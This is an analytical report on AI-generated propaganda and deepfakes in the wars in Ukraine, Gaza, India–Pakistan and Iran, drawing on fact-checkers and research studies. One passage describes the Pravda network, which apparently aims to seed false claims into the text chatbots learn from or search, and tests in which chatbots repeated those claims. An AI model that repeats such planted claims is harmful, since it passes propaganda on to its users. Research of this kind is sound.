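AI was more useful for work that audiences hardly notice. Thousands of TikTok videos in seven languages accused Ukraine's leaders of corruption, using synthetic narrators with neutral accents to hide the videos' Russian origin. DFRLab and BBC Verify jointly investigated the videos, which were part of the largest influence operation found on TikTok up to then. Another campaign, Doppelganger, used AI to write articles for its imitation news sites. Meta found that these sites did not "get much amplification by authentic audiences"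 on its platforms, CyberScoop reported.

Several later operations produced far more. The best documented is Storm-1516, which VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, has followed since late 2023. VIGINUM counted 77 Storm-1516 operations up to 5 March 2025 and judged that their main aim was to discredit the Ukrainian government so that Western countries would stop their aid. The operators invent a scandal, present it through a deepfake or an amateur actor posing as a witness, and pass it to fake news sites and friendly influencers. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that Microsoft's threat analysts recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for the network in the first three months of 2026. One operation can use many videos, so the two counts cannot be compared to show growth, and neither measures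 how many people saw the material. By September 2026 the network had also turned to the Baltic states. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) says the operation, which has been publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence, tried to undermine trust in those countries' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine.

Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, targets people who debunk fakes. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a reprint from Wired, describes how its operators post AI-made content and then email hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checking organisations to ask whether it is real. Publishing a debunk shows the fake to readers who would otherwise never have seen it. It also adds an entry to the archives that researchers use to estimate how common fakes are, so this kind of operation can look larger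 than the audience it reaches on its own would suggest. Bluesky had suspended 65% of the fake accounts identified by researchers studying the campaign, while X had done little.

The Pravda network is a group of well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram posts in dozens of languages. Researchers suggested in 2025 that it may be aimed less at human readers than at getting those claims into the text that chatbots learn from or search. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots that year on false claims the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found a rate of about 5% with a different set of questions. They concluded that chatbots cited such sites mainly where reliable sources had published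 little on the subject. Both tests are too old to show how the chatbots of late 2026 behave.

Official totals are large but hard to interpret. Odessa Journal reports that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation has counted 191 Russian information operations since the start of 2025, with at least 84.5 million views in total. The Center is part of a government at war with Russia, and its count does not separate Ukrainian viewers from foreign ones or from automated accounts. UNITED24 Media reports that the EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025, 27% of which involved AI.

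### A propaganda site before and after AI

These counts do not show what AI added, because nobody knows what the same operators would have produced without it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an answer with a study of DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site, because researchers could identify the day the site changed its method. DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. It had helped spread more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, by the time the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one story that claimed Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

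Most of the site's articles were background material that made it look like a real newspaper. The operators copied them word for word from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, an American hyperpartisan site, until 20 September 2023. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere the same day, mostly by Fox News and Russian state media. The operators had also failed to delete some of the model's notes. One stated that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the article. Others described the slant the model had applied, such as cynicism about the US government and NATO. Some scored the source story for importance, which suggests that the operators also used AI to choose stories.

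Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as the baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious.

Wack and colleagues then measured the range of topics with a statistical method that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics. If *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i* in an article, the article's entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which they call almost a doubling, but the increase is about 55%. Entropy also measures the mixture within each article, so a site could cover 28 subjects in 28 narrow articles and still score close to zero. The wider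 set of outlets from which the site took its stories is better evidence that its coverage broadened.

A second test used a language model to score how well a given statement described each article, from 0 to 1.

| Statement | Average score, June 2023 | Average score, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| The text mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| This is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
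| This is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

War reporting mentions guns, and Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, so Wack and colleagues controlled for whether articles discussed Israel or Ukraine. The increases for guns and crime remained. The researchers could not tell whether the operators wanted this change or it was a side effect of the new method.

The persuasion test was a survey experiment with 880 American adults, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation. Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from each period. Participants read an article, rated their agreement with its main claim from 1 to 5, and rated the credibility of the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility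 ratings were practically the same for the two periods (a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, *p* = 0.51).

AI increased the amount of propaganda without making it more convincing. The AI-assisted articles were compared with text that professional propagandists and partisan writers had written to persuade, so matching it was a real achievement for a 2023 model. But participants in the experiment had agreed to read the articles, so it does not show how many people visited DC Weekly or whether the extra articles brought in more readers. The study also covered only one site, with no similar AI-free site for comparison, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time. After DC Weekly was exposed, the campaign quickly set up several similar sites. American AI companies can close accounts when they find operations like this, but *How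 AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) describes Russia's use of Chinese AI, which those companies do not control.

### Invented soldiers and invented advances

Video generators let propagandists make fakes without impersonating anyone famous. The Center for Countering Disinformation lists images of invented soldiers and relatives, made only to stir emotion, among the fakes of 2025. In such a clip, a young man in uniform might weep or beg to go home. This is harder to rebut than the Zelensky video because no real person can come forward to deny it. These clips also resurface, and in September 2026 Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier* (2026) found one circulating on Facebook again as part of a compilation.

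Fakes of named people also continued. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread deepfakes of two Ukrainian members of parliament calling for surrender and peace talks. The website gen-ai.news (2026), in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*, cites NewsGuard's figure of about 130,000 views in two weeks. A single copy of the Zelensky fake got nearly that many views on Twitter the day it appeared. Lawmakers are less famous than the president and the platforms differ, but the message did not reach a visibly larger audience despite four years of improvement in the tools.

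The newest use of AI fakes is to claim territory. In September the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that maps the fighting, reported that Russian sources increasingly relied on AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim control of places Russia had not taken (Bern, *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, 2026). By November ISW had identified 35 such videos, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Many had obvious errors, such as soldiers of impossible size or flags that vanished into bushes. The true number is probably higher, because cleaner fakes are more likely to escape notice.

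In one video circulated by Russia's defence ministry, a soldier waves a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillia, a town in the Donetsk region. The flag suddenly jumps so that its opposite edge is on the pole. Putin had announced the town's capture, but Ukrainian troops still held it nearly three weeks later. Similar fakes kept appearing after the investigation was published. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a 15 November clip of a supposed Russian artillery strike in Druzhkivka. ISW cited the clip as AI-altered.

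Byman and colleagues had imagined a fake flag-raising that would make a city's defenders flee. But soldiers defending a town know that it hasn't fallen, and these videos seem better suited to viewers far from the front. Daniel Mealie of ISW said they help present a Russian victory as inevitable, but he judged that individual units made them on their own initiative. People familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that officers falsely report capturing territory because Putin demands progress, and that the army then plans its next operations around positions it does not hold. If so, the Russian command may have been misled more than anyone in Ukraine.

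AI has probably added only modestly to false reporting in the Russian army, which was common long before AI fakes. Military bloggers call these false reports "pretty reports". Russian soldiers also slip into villages in pairs to film themselves with a real flag. Sources in Ukraine's military command told BBC News Ukraine that this infiltration remained the main tactic, and that units turned to AI when they could not get even a small group inside.

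In December the military analyst Rob Lee said that the Russian command had recently removed a regiment commander near Dobropillia. According to ISW, as reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026), he had presented AI-manipulated videos as proof of advances that never happened. ISW treats the dismissal as unconfirmed and does not know whether it was an isolated case. If the report is true, he lost his post because his superiors had stopped believing the videos.

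## What did AI fakes do in Gaza and in the India–Pakistan fighting of 2025?

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began bombing Gaza, misleading images spread widely on social media, but most were real pictures with false captions. Brookings judges that AI-generated material made up only a small fraction of the misleading content in the first days, though it gives no figure. It attributes the spread of misleading content to a shortage of credible news, payments for viral posts, changes in platform policy and the break-up of the online spaces where journalists used to find witnesses.

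Those causes explain why falsehoods spread, but not why so few were made with AI. The most likely reason is that AI had little to add. In 2023 the public tools could make still images and clone voices, but not convincing combat video. Real footage of earlier bombardments was free and convincing, and needed only a new caption. Other claims needed no picture. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, a study from Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, cite the story that Hamas had killed 40 babies, which President Biden repeated and which they class as a myth. Their short review of Gaza covers only Israeli deception, so it can't show how the two sides compared.

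### "All Eyes on Rafah"

The most-shared AI image of the Gaza war probably deceived very few of the people who shared it. It shows a vast camp from above, with white tents arranged to spell "All eyes on Rafah". DW's *All eyes on Rafah* (2024) reports that it began to spread on 27 May 2024, the day after an Israeli airstrike killed dozens of civilians in Rafah, in southern Gaza. A Malaysian user had posted it as an Instagram template, which makes reposting easy, and Instagram counted more than 47 million shares by 30 May, according to BBC's *All Eyes on Rafah*. Michigan Public (2024) identifies the user as Amirul Shah, a college student and photographer. Another Malaysian, known as AbKa, believes Shah edited an image that she had made.

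The image showed a slogan written in tents, which does not pass for a news photograph, so it was not a deepfake. People who shared it wanted to be seen supporting the cause, and the phrase had already appeared at rallies for months. The image may have mobilised people who agreed with it more than it persuaded anyone else, but nobody measured either effect.

Critics called the image sanitised. Oscar and Fahd (2024), in *All Eyes on Rafah*, asked why it had captured the world's attention when thousands of real pictures were coming out of Gaza. Part of the answer may be that platforms regularly hid real images of death and suffering behind content filters, as 404 Media's *All Eyes on Rafah’s Virality Creates Market for AI Spam About Palestine* reported. An invented scene with no bodies is less likely to trigger a filter. 404 Media also found that the template's success led to a boom in AI images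 of the attack, which repeatedly went viral on Facebook and Instagram. Ettinger reported in the Daily Dot that pro-Israel users responded with their own shareable image evoking 7 October.

### The commenting network

AI also wrote comments for invented people. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), a case study from its May report on covert influence operations, describes a network run by STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm. STOIC used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments in English and Hebrew and to create personas of a given age, gender and location. It posted this material on Instagram, Facebook, X and four fake activist group websites.

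The network targeted audiences in Canada, the United States and Israel. In Canada it warned of "radical Islamists", and in the United States it accused pro-Palestinian student protesters of promoting antisemitism and terrorism. Other posts attacked UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, or presented Qatar's investments as a threat to American life. Its Hebrew posts praised Israel's trade union federation, which suggests that the firm behind the network served more than one interest. In May it began criticising India's ruling party, and OpenAI disrupted some of that activity within 24 hours.

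The execution was poor. Several accounts used the same profile picture, and sometimes two of them replied to the same post. One comment about Qatar "buying up" America appeared under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. The network had almost no real audience, so its fake accounts commented on its own posts to simulate one. A YouTube channel for the Canadian campaign had one video, which had no views.

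OpenAI rated the operation 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, meaning that it posted on several platforms but nobody outside the network significantly amplified it. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that misuse of its product achieved little. It also acknowledged that Meta and X had already removed many accounts, so its engagement figures may be incomplete. Even so, the result fits the point Goldstein and colleagues made a year earlier, that a propagandist needs distribution and a receptive audience as well as text, since STOIC had only the text.

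The same May 2024 report, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, also describes an Iranian group, the International Union of Virtual Media, that used OpenAI's models to write and translate long articles for its website. The Times of Israel's *OpenAI says it disrupted covert influence operation by Israeli firm STOIC* quotes OpenAI's finding that none of the operations in the report reached a substantial audience. In August 2026, after the Gaza ceasefire, Khan, Khan and colleagues still listed AI as one of several Israeli tools, alongside paid advertisements and bot accounts, but did not estimate its share.

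### Four days in May

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan, calling the attack Operation Sindoor. The two countries fought with missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May.

Two studies published soon afterwards found that recycled footage was again the main method. For *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025), a report for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate in Washington, Khan, Raj and Khan collected 1,200 posts from X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. They called recycled images the dominant technique on both sides but published no breakdown. BOOM published 101 fact-checks that month, 69 of them about the conflict (*Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo*, 2025). Old or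 unrelated material accounted for 64.4% of the 101, and 13 involved AI. AI therefore featured in at most 13 of the 69 checks on the conflict, or 19%.

The table below compares how many views individual false claims received on X. The figure for the stadium image is the highest view count that Khan, Raj and Khan report. The other figures come from *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), an analysis of X by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation.

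| Claim on X | What it really was | Views | Community Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian strikes ruined Rawalpindi's stadium | AI image | 9.6 million | None |
| An Indian carrier attacked Karachi | Plane crash in Philadelphia, January 2025 | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Pakistan's government promises a "befitting reply" | Montage with a clip from Arma 3 | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
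| Karachi's port "is in ashes" | Written claim | 2 million | None |
| Pakistan's military spokesman admits losing two jets | AI voice on an old video | 824,800 | None |
| Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" | AI video | 793,300 | Within 24 hours |

These posts are among the most successful, so they do not show how a typical fake performed. A post could reach millions without AI, as one sentence about Karachi did. Of the 437 posts on X that Khan, Raj and Khan examined, 73 (one in six) carried a Community Note.

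In the India–Pakistan fighting, both sides made deepfakes of enemy leaders conceding. People in India shared one of Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, admitting defeat. Others showed India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and home minister apologising to Pakistan.

According to Khan, Raj and Khan, the most sustained AI campaign targeted Shivangi Singh, a squadron leader in the Indian Air Force. Posts falsely claimed that she had ejected from her jet and that Pakistan had captured her, and AI images and videos then showed her in custody. Khan, Khan and colleagues, whose data run from May to December 2025, found that much of the AI material about Indian women on TikTok was sexualised. Some YouTube clips showed Pakistani pilots consoling weeping Indian servicewomen or offering a captured pilot tea, a joke about an Indian pilot whom Pakistan captured in 2019. None of the eight uses Byman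 and colleagues had listed covers this kind of humiliation.

Khan, Khan and colleagues found that Pakistani YouTube content about the conflict consisted largely of AI clips. This doesn't necessarily contradict BOOM's low count, because BOOM checks claims that readers might take for news, and many of these clips were victory fantasies not seriously presented as real. They also say that their study doesn't measure how common disinformation was or how it affected opinion.

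### The altered briefing

The video of the Pakistani spokesman is the clearest case of news organisations repeating a wartime deepfake as fact. It shows Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, head of the Pakistani military's media wing, telling reporters that "two JF-17 aircraft were lost during active duty", referring to a fighter that Pakistan flies. He then offers prayers for the families of the dead and calls for dialogue, in a mixture of English and Urdu. Oddly, he calls the fighting Operation Sindoor, India's name for its own attack, which might have alerted an editor.

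Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* traced the footage to a press conference on 27 December 2024. The Indian fact-checkers matched a shot of reporters taking notes, with the same people in the same order and clothes. A detection tool rated the audio 99% likely to be AI-made and the visuals only 3%. Hany Farid told Chatterjee, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, that his models "convincingly flag the voice as AI-generated" and that the mouth was out of sync with it. Someone had apparently altered the lips in real briefing footage to match a cloned voice, which is much easier than generating the whole scene.

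The video appeared on 8 May, the second day of the fighting, and its maker is unknown. By 14 May the two most popular posts of it on X, both from verified accounts, had 824,800 and 365,000 views. Sagar and Mahajan (2025) wrote in *The Digital Frontier*, an India Today article, that users had shared the clip nearly 700,000 times on X. They probably meant views, since the most-viewed post had only 1,300 likes. People also shared the video on WhatsApp, where nobody can count the audience.

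Four Indian outlets reported the admission as real. News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip on 8 May, and the Times of India published a story that day saying Pakistan had admitted the losses. The Statesman and the Free Press Journal ran similar stories. Three of the four later took their reports down. The Times of India rewrote its headline and text, but the old headline remained in the web address. Alt News documents the changes from archived copies but does not say when the outlets made them, so it is unclear how long the false reports stayed up.

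Rebuttals came quickly. An account on X that analyses open-source material warned on 8 May that the video seemed to be AI-altered, and The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) repeated the warning in Pakistan. The newspaper wrongly thought the forgers had used that day's briefing, but it was right that the admission was fake. BOOM published Farid's detailed debunk at 1:15 pm on 9 May, at most 37 hours after the video appeared. Neither of the two leading posts had received a Community Note when ISD examined them.

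Indian newsrooms could have caught this fake without a forensic expert. Soch Fact Check (2025), a Pakistani organisation, looked through the spokesman's press conferences since the Pahalgam attack and found no such statement. Pakistan's state television had not broadcast one either. Pakistani denials were harder to see, however, because the Indian government had blocked some Pakistani outlets on YouTube and ordered X to restrict about 8,000 accounts.

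The video's audience was easier to deceive than the Zelensky fake's. Ukrainians knew their president's voice and heard his denial within hours. Indian viewers knew the Pakistani spokesman less well and probably expected Pakistan to hide its losses, so they would have given little weight to a denial from Islamabad. The claim was also plausible because both air forces were in combat and neither government was open about its losses. India did not acknowledge losing any jets until 31 May, three weeks after the ceasefire.

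### Hours to judge

In the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025), Jency Jacob, BOOM's managing editor, said news desk editors used to vet a report before it reached the anchor, who may now be reading it straight from a phone. He also thought Indian channels were unhappy with how little the government was telling them. Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, had examined about 70 separate false posts by the end of 7 May. He said falsehoods in the longer wars in Gaza and Ukraine had "trickled out over several days."

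The worst television errors that week did not involve AI. On 9 May Times Now Navbharat falsely announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan. At least ten Indian news channels relied on social media posts to report an attack on Karachi's port. Several channels called Qari Mohammad Iqbal a terrorist from Pakistan after cross-border shelling killed him. He was a 46-year-old seminary teacher from Poonch, on the Indian side, and the local police denied the story. The newsrooms that accepted the deepfake accepted captions and rumours just as readily, so its realism may have mattered less than the demand for good news.

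Some people spread false claims without caring whether they were true. The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist outlet, told its followers on X, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." Its YouTube channel also shared the altered briefing.

The war in Gaza lasted longer than this crisis and produced more genuine pictures. Gaza's residents and journalists filmed the destruction around them for two years. Israeli strikes killed hundreds of those journalists, whom Khan, Khan and colleagues credit with countering false accounts. The India–Pakistan fighting was mostly an exchange at long range, and few witnesses could film the loss of a jet. A recorded confession stood in for such footage. The Indian channels Aaj Tak, Business Today and ABP News also presented Israeli strikes on Gaza from October 2023 as Indian strikes on Pakistan. The comparison cannot isolate the effect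 of time pressure, because AI tools had also improved between the two wars.

Khan, Raj and Khan write that online disinformation "fed into real-world escalation", but they don't identify any decision it changed. The altered briefing changed what several newsrooms published. It is unknown whether it also changed how the two sides fought, and the ceasefire came two days later.

### After the ceasefire

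Deepfakes kept appearing after the fighting ended because both countries still claimed to have won. In August 2025, Dawn (2025) debunked a deepfake that closely mirrored the Pakistani briefing. In it, India's army chief seemed to admit the loss of 250 soldiers and six jets, the same number of Indian aircraft that Pakistan claimed to have shot down.

Later fakes were about new events. On 21 November 2025 an Indian-built Tejas fighter crashed at the Dubai Air Show, killing its pilot. Within hours a deepfake showed India's air chief criticising the government for buying the jet. Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury (2025), in *How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X*, linked the deepfake to other fakes of Indian military and political leaders and judged them part of a coordinated influence operation.

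*AI-Altered Videos of Pakistan’s Defence Minister Being Shared as Real* (Anika K, 2026) debunked two fabricated statements attributed to Khawaja Asif in September 2026. Two months later, *Viral Video of Rajnath Singh Commenting on BJP’s ‘Rafale Scam’*, also by Anika K, examined a deepfake of India’s defence minister. In the fake, Singh says that India would have lost an entire squadron to Pakistan in May 2025 without its French-made Rafale jets. India’s opposition has long criticised the ruling party’s purchase of those jets, so a fake about the war could also serve a domestic political dispute eighteen months after the ceasefire.

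## What changed in the Iran wars of 2025 and 2026?

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, a month after the ceasefire between India and Pakistan. By then Google's Veo 3 could turn a written description into a realistic clip with matching sound, usually eight seconds long. Recycled footage had dominated during the fighting between India and Pakistan, but in the two Iran wars invented scenes became an ordinary part of what people saw online.

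Some of this material was covert deception, which hides that the content is fake or who is behind it. Some was made only to earn money from views, and some, such as Iran's Lego-style videos, was openly artificial propaganda.

### Twelve days in June 2025

When explosions shook Tehran on 13 June, staff at Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, expected the usual old pictures with false captions. Factnameh's *The First AI War* reports that they found none, because residents were posting so much real footage. State television did use an old clip that day of missiles exploding over the sea, which a YouTube channel had posted in March 2022 as footage of Russian launches in the Black Sea.

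According to Factnameh, the flood of AI fakes began after Iran fired missiles back at Israel. Most showed damage that Iran had not done. The Tehran Times posted a bird's-eye view of a ruined city as "Doomsday in Tel Aviv", which Factnameh traced to an Arabic TikTok account that specialises in AI scenes of destruction. Three other Iranian outlets, Fars News, Nour News and Shargh, then published a "before and after" film of Tel Aviv that was almost entirely AI-generated. *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting* (Chopra, Itthipongmaetee and Nass, 2025) pointed out that another Tehran Times clip still had its Veo watermark. The watermark and the TikTok source suggest that state outlets were collecting other people's clips more than making their own.

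The claim that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35 fighters lasted longest. State television broadcast one supposed photograph of the wreckage that had a misplaced Star of David and untouched grass around the crash site. Officials and state media repeated the claim for weeks. On 10 July state television withdrew it and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation".

Iranians had few ways to check such stories. Alimardani and Gregory (2025) report in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* that the government had imposed a near-total internet blackout by 18 June, and that people depended almost entirely on official news until some connections returned on 21 June. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told Chopra and colleagues that ordinary Iranians seemed to be the main target. NewsGuard had found 51 websites spreading more than a dozen false claims about the war, including AI pictures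 of destruction in Tel Aviv and reports of captured Israeli pilots.

Supporters of Israel shared AI videos too. One showed Iranians cheering "We Love Israel!", and others showed pro-Israel protests in Tehran that never happened. A similar fake showed Israelis demonstrating for peace with signs in gibberish that resembled Hebrew. The makers of these crowd scenes are unknown.

Perhaps the most dangerous message of the war did not require AI. One Sunday evening, Israelis received texts from "OREFAlert", a sender name imitating the Home Front Command, the military body that tells civilians when to take shelter. The Jerusalem Post reported that the texts warned of terrorist attacks inside bomb shelters and told people to stay out of the shelters until further notice. Ynet's *Fake missiles, phantom pilots and spoofed alerts* reported that tens of thousands of people received them. Israel's National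 Cyber Directorate quickly said the alerts were false, and officials suspected Iranian or pro-Iranian groups. It is unknown whether anyone stayed out of a shelter because of the texts.

### The Evin Prison video

On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. At 12:05 that afternoon, during the strikes, the X account @KarNiloufar posted a six-second black-and-white video that looked like security-camera footage and showed an explosion blowing the prison gate open. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared the clip with the words "Viva la libertad, carajo!" DW reports that the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used it and later removed it. Alimardani and Gregory add Sky News to the list.

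The attack did happen, but the video of it was almost certainly fake. DW matched the gate in the clip to a 2023 photograph, down to the missing tiles beside it. The shrubs in the clip were bare, although it was June and genuine pictures of the damage showed them in leaf. CBS News also noted an incorrect sign above the door. Hany Farid thought someone had probably used an AI tool to animate the old photograph, but he cautioned that heavy compression made the file hard to analyse.

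The fake showed a precise strike opening a hated prison, which made the attack look less deadly than it was. Iranian authorities said the strikes killed 80 people, and human rights groups reported deaths among prisoners and nearby residents.

Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab linked the clip to a network of more than 50 fake X accounts, which they named PRISONBREAK (*We Say You Want a Revolution*, 2025). The accounts dated from 2023 but had published 99.5% of their posts since January 2025. About half had registered with the same obscure email domain. The network posted during Middle Eastern working hours and mostly from X's desktop site, although people mainly use X on their phones.

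At 12:36, 18 minutes after the last strike, the accounts began telling people in Tehran that the area around the prison was safe and that they should go there and free the inmates. Most of these posts drew almost no views, but one that mixed AI imagery with apparently real footage of guards abusing prisoners reached 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. No crowd came. Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon and moved the inmates elsewhere, so people who had followed the advice could have run into those forces.

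The prison video belonged to a longer campaign to overthrow Iran's government. On 15 June the accounts urged Iranians to empty their bank accounts and showed queues at cash machines, in which one person's body blurred and lost its shape. From 20 to 22 June they asked people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at 8 pm. Videos of people supposedly doing so drew between 20,000 and 60,000 views each, well above the network's usual numbers. Several were clips that unrelated accounts had posted days before, and the operators had cropped some of them, possibly to hide the source. In August the network shared a deepfake of three well-known singers, all of whom Iran had jailed, singing a protest anthem with new lyrics calling for an uprising. The video had 466 views on YouTube when Citizen Lab checked.

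Citizen Lab could not prove who ran PRISONBREAK. It judged that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor. It considered American responsibility less likely but possible, and responsibility by any other government unlikely. Its argument relies heavily on timing. The network posted its video one minute before the earliest genuine footage of the aftermath that the researchers found on X. That alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bombing had begun 48 minutes before the post and modern tools can animate a photograph in a few minutes. Citizen Lab accepts that a professional group could conceivably have made the material without advance notice. That explanation fits less well with the professionally edited second video, which appeared within an hour of the last bomb, or with the posts about unrest in Iran that began alongside Israel's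 first strikes on 13 June.

According to Dawn, Israeli newspapers separately investigated and found that Israeli-funded campaigns in Persian used fake Iranian personas and AI to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah.

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at several Gulf states. A ceasefire began on 8 April. In mid-June the two sides reportedly agreed to end the fighting and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, according to Global Times' *GT investigates* (2026), but they were fighting again by 8 July. Most of the evidence about fakes comes from the first month of the war.

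The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, as The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports. This is a minimum, because it covers only the fakes that reporters found. Each fake could appear in hundreds of posts. Cyabra, a firm that analyses social media, found that most of the fakes supported Iran's side, though that doesn't mean Iran made them.

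Estimates of how often the fakes were viewed vary. In the first week, BBC Verify put the combined views of the fakes it had examined at hundreds of millions, according to MyJoyOnline. Nearly a week later, ABC17 News reported tens of millions, so the two figures evidently cover different sets of fakes. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify wrote on 4 March that the war "might have already broken the record" for viral AI fakes in a conflict. The claim is plausible, but he gave no number for earlier wars.

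Many of the new fakes showed American defeats that never happened. Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes fakes of captured US troops kneeling beside Iranian flags, a soldier weeping in a bombed embassy and the wreck of an American fleet. Iranian officials were making similar claims without pictures. Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that more than 500 American troops had died, a claim that Factnameh's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* calls baseless.

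The Tehran Times used its satellite picture to support one such claim. On 28 February the newspaper relayed a statement from Iran's Revolutionary Guards that they had completely destroyed an American early-warning radar in Qatar. Tereszcuk found that by 3 March neither government and no new satellite image had confirmed this. The newspaper then posted a pair of pictures labelled "An American radar in Qatar", which received more than 950,000 views. DW identified the site as the US naval base in Bahrain, so this was evidently the doctored image that BBC Verify examined.

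Iran had hit both Qatar and Bahrain. AAP FactCheck cites an Al Jazeera report that two ballistic missiles struck Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar, and genuine satellite images showed damage at the Bahrain base. The newspaper could have illustrated a true story about Bahrain with real pictures, but it had no picture of the destroyed radar. A second fake, which Factnameh examined, showed the radar standing on the ground, although the real one sits on top of a large building.

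Other forgers posed as satellite companies. An X account in the name of MizarVision, a Shanghai firm that publishes only on Chinese platforms, posted a picture of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery on fire. DW found that the plumes of smoke were near-identical copies. The Decoder reports that real images arrived too late to refute such fakes quickly because the satellite company Planet Labs had extended its delay on pictures of the region from four days to two weeks.

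*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that US strikes hit a primary school in the city of Minab on the first day of the war. Iran's embassy in Austria illustrated the deaths there by publishing an AI-made picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that never existed.

Israel used AI under its own name. A 72-second video on Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account showed him urging Iranians in Farsi, which he does not speak, to take to the streets. Spanish fact-checkers found that the picture was real and the voice was AI-generated, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. The message was his own, so the clip could mislead viewers only about whether he spoke Farsi. Factnameh also found AI-made or manipulated clips, by unknown makers, of Revolutionary Guards fleeing with their families.

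As in 2025, some of the most direct attempts to change behaviour came through phones. On 28 February hackers used BadeSaba, an Iranian prayer-calendar app with five million downloads, to send messages urging soldiers to lay down their weapons. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times mentions an unattributed view that Israel and the United States were responsible. Israelis again received texts that imitated the Home Front Command. Ynet's *'Netanyahu is dead' and 'shelter app'* reports that some appeared inside existing message threads and linked to a malicious "shelter" app.

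### Clips made for views, and X's attempt to stop paying for them

Some viral war fakes were labelled as AI-generated when first posted. SEE Check's *AI Videos and Images Do Not Show Real Scenes From the War* describes a clip of missiles hitting Tel Aviv that first appeared on 2 March on a Facebook page called "Vids Booster", which stated clearly that AI had made it. The clip then spread on social media as real footage of an Iranian attack. The page's owner probably wanted views, and the deception began with the people who copied the video.

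X's rule of 3 March targeted this trade by suspending revenue sharing for creators who posted undisclosed AI war video.

The rule had several gaps:

- It covered video only, so the Tehran Times satellite picture fell outside it.
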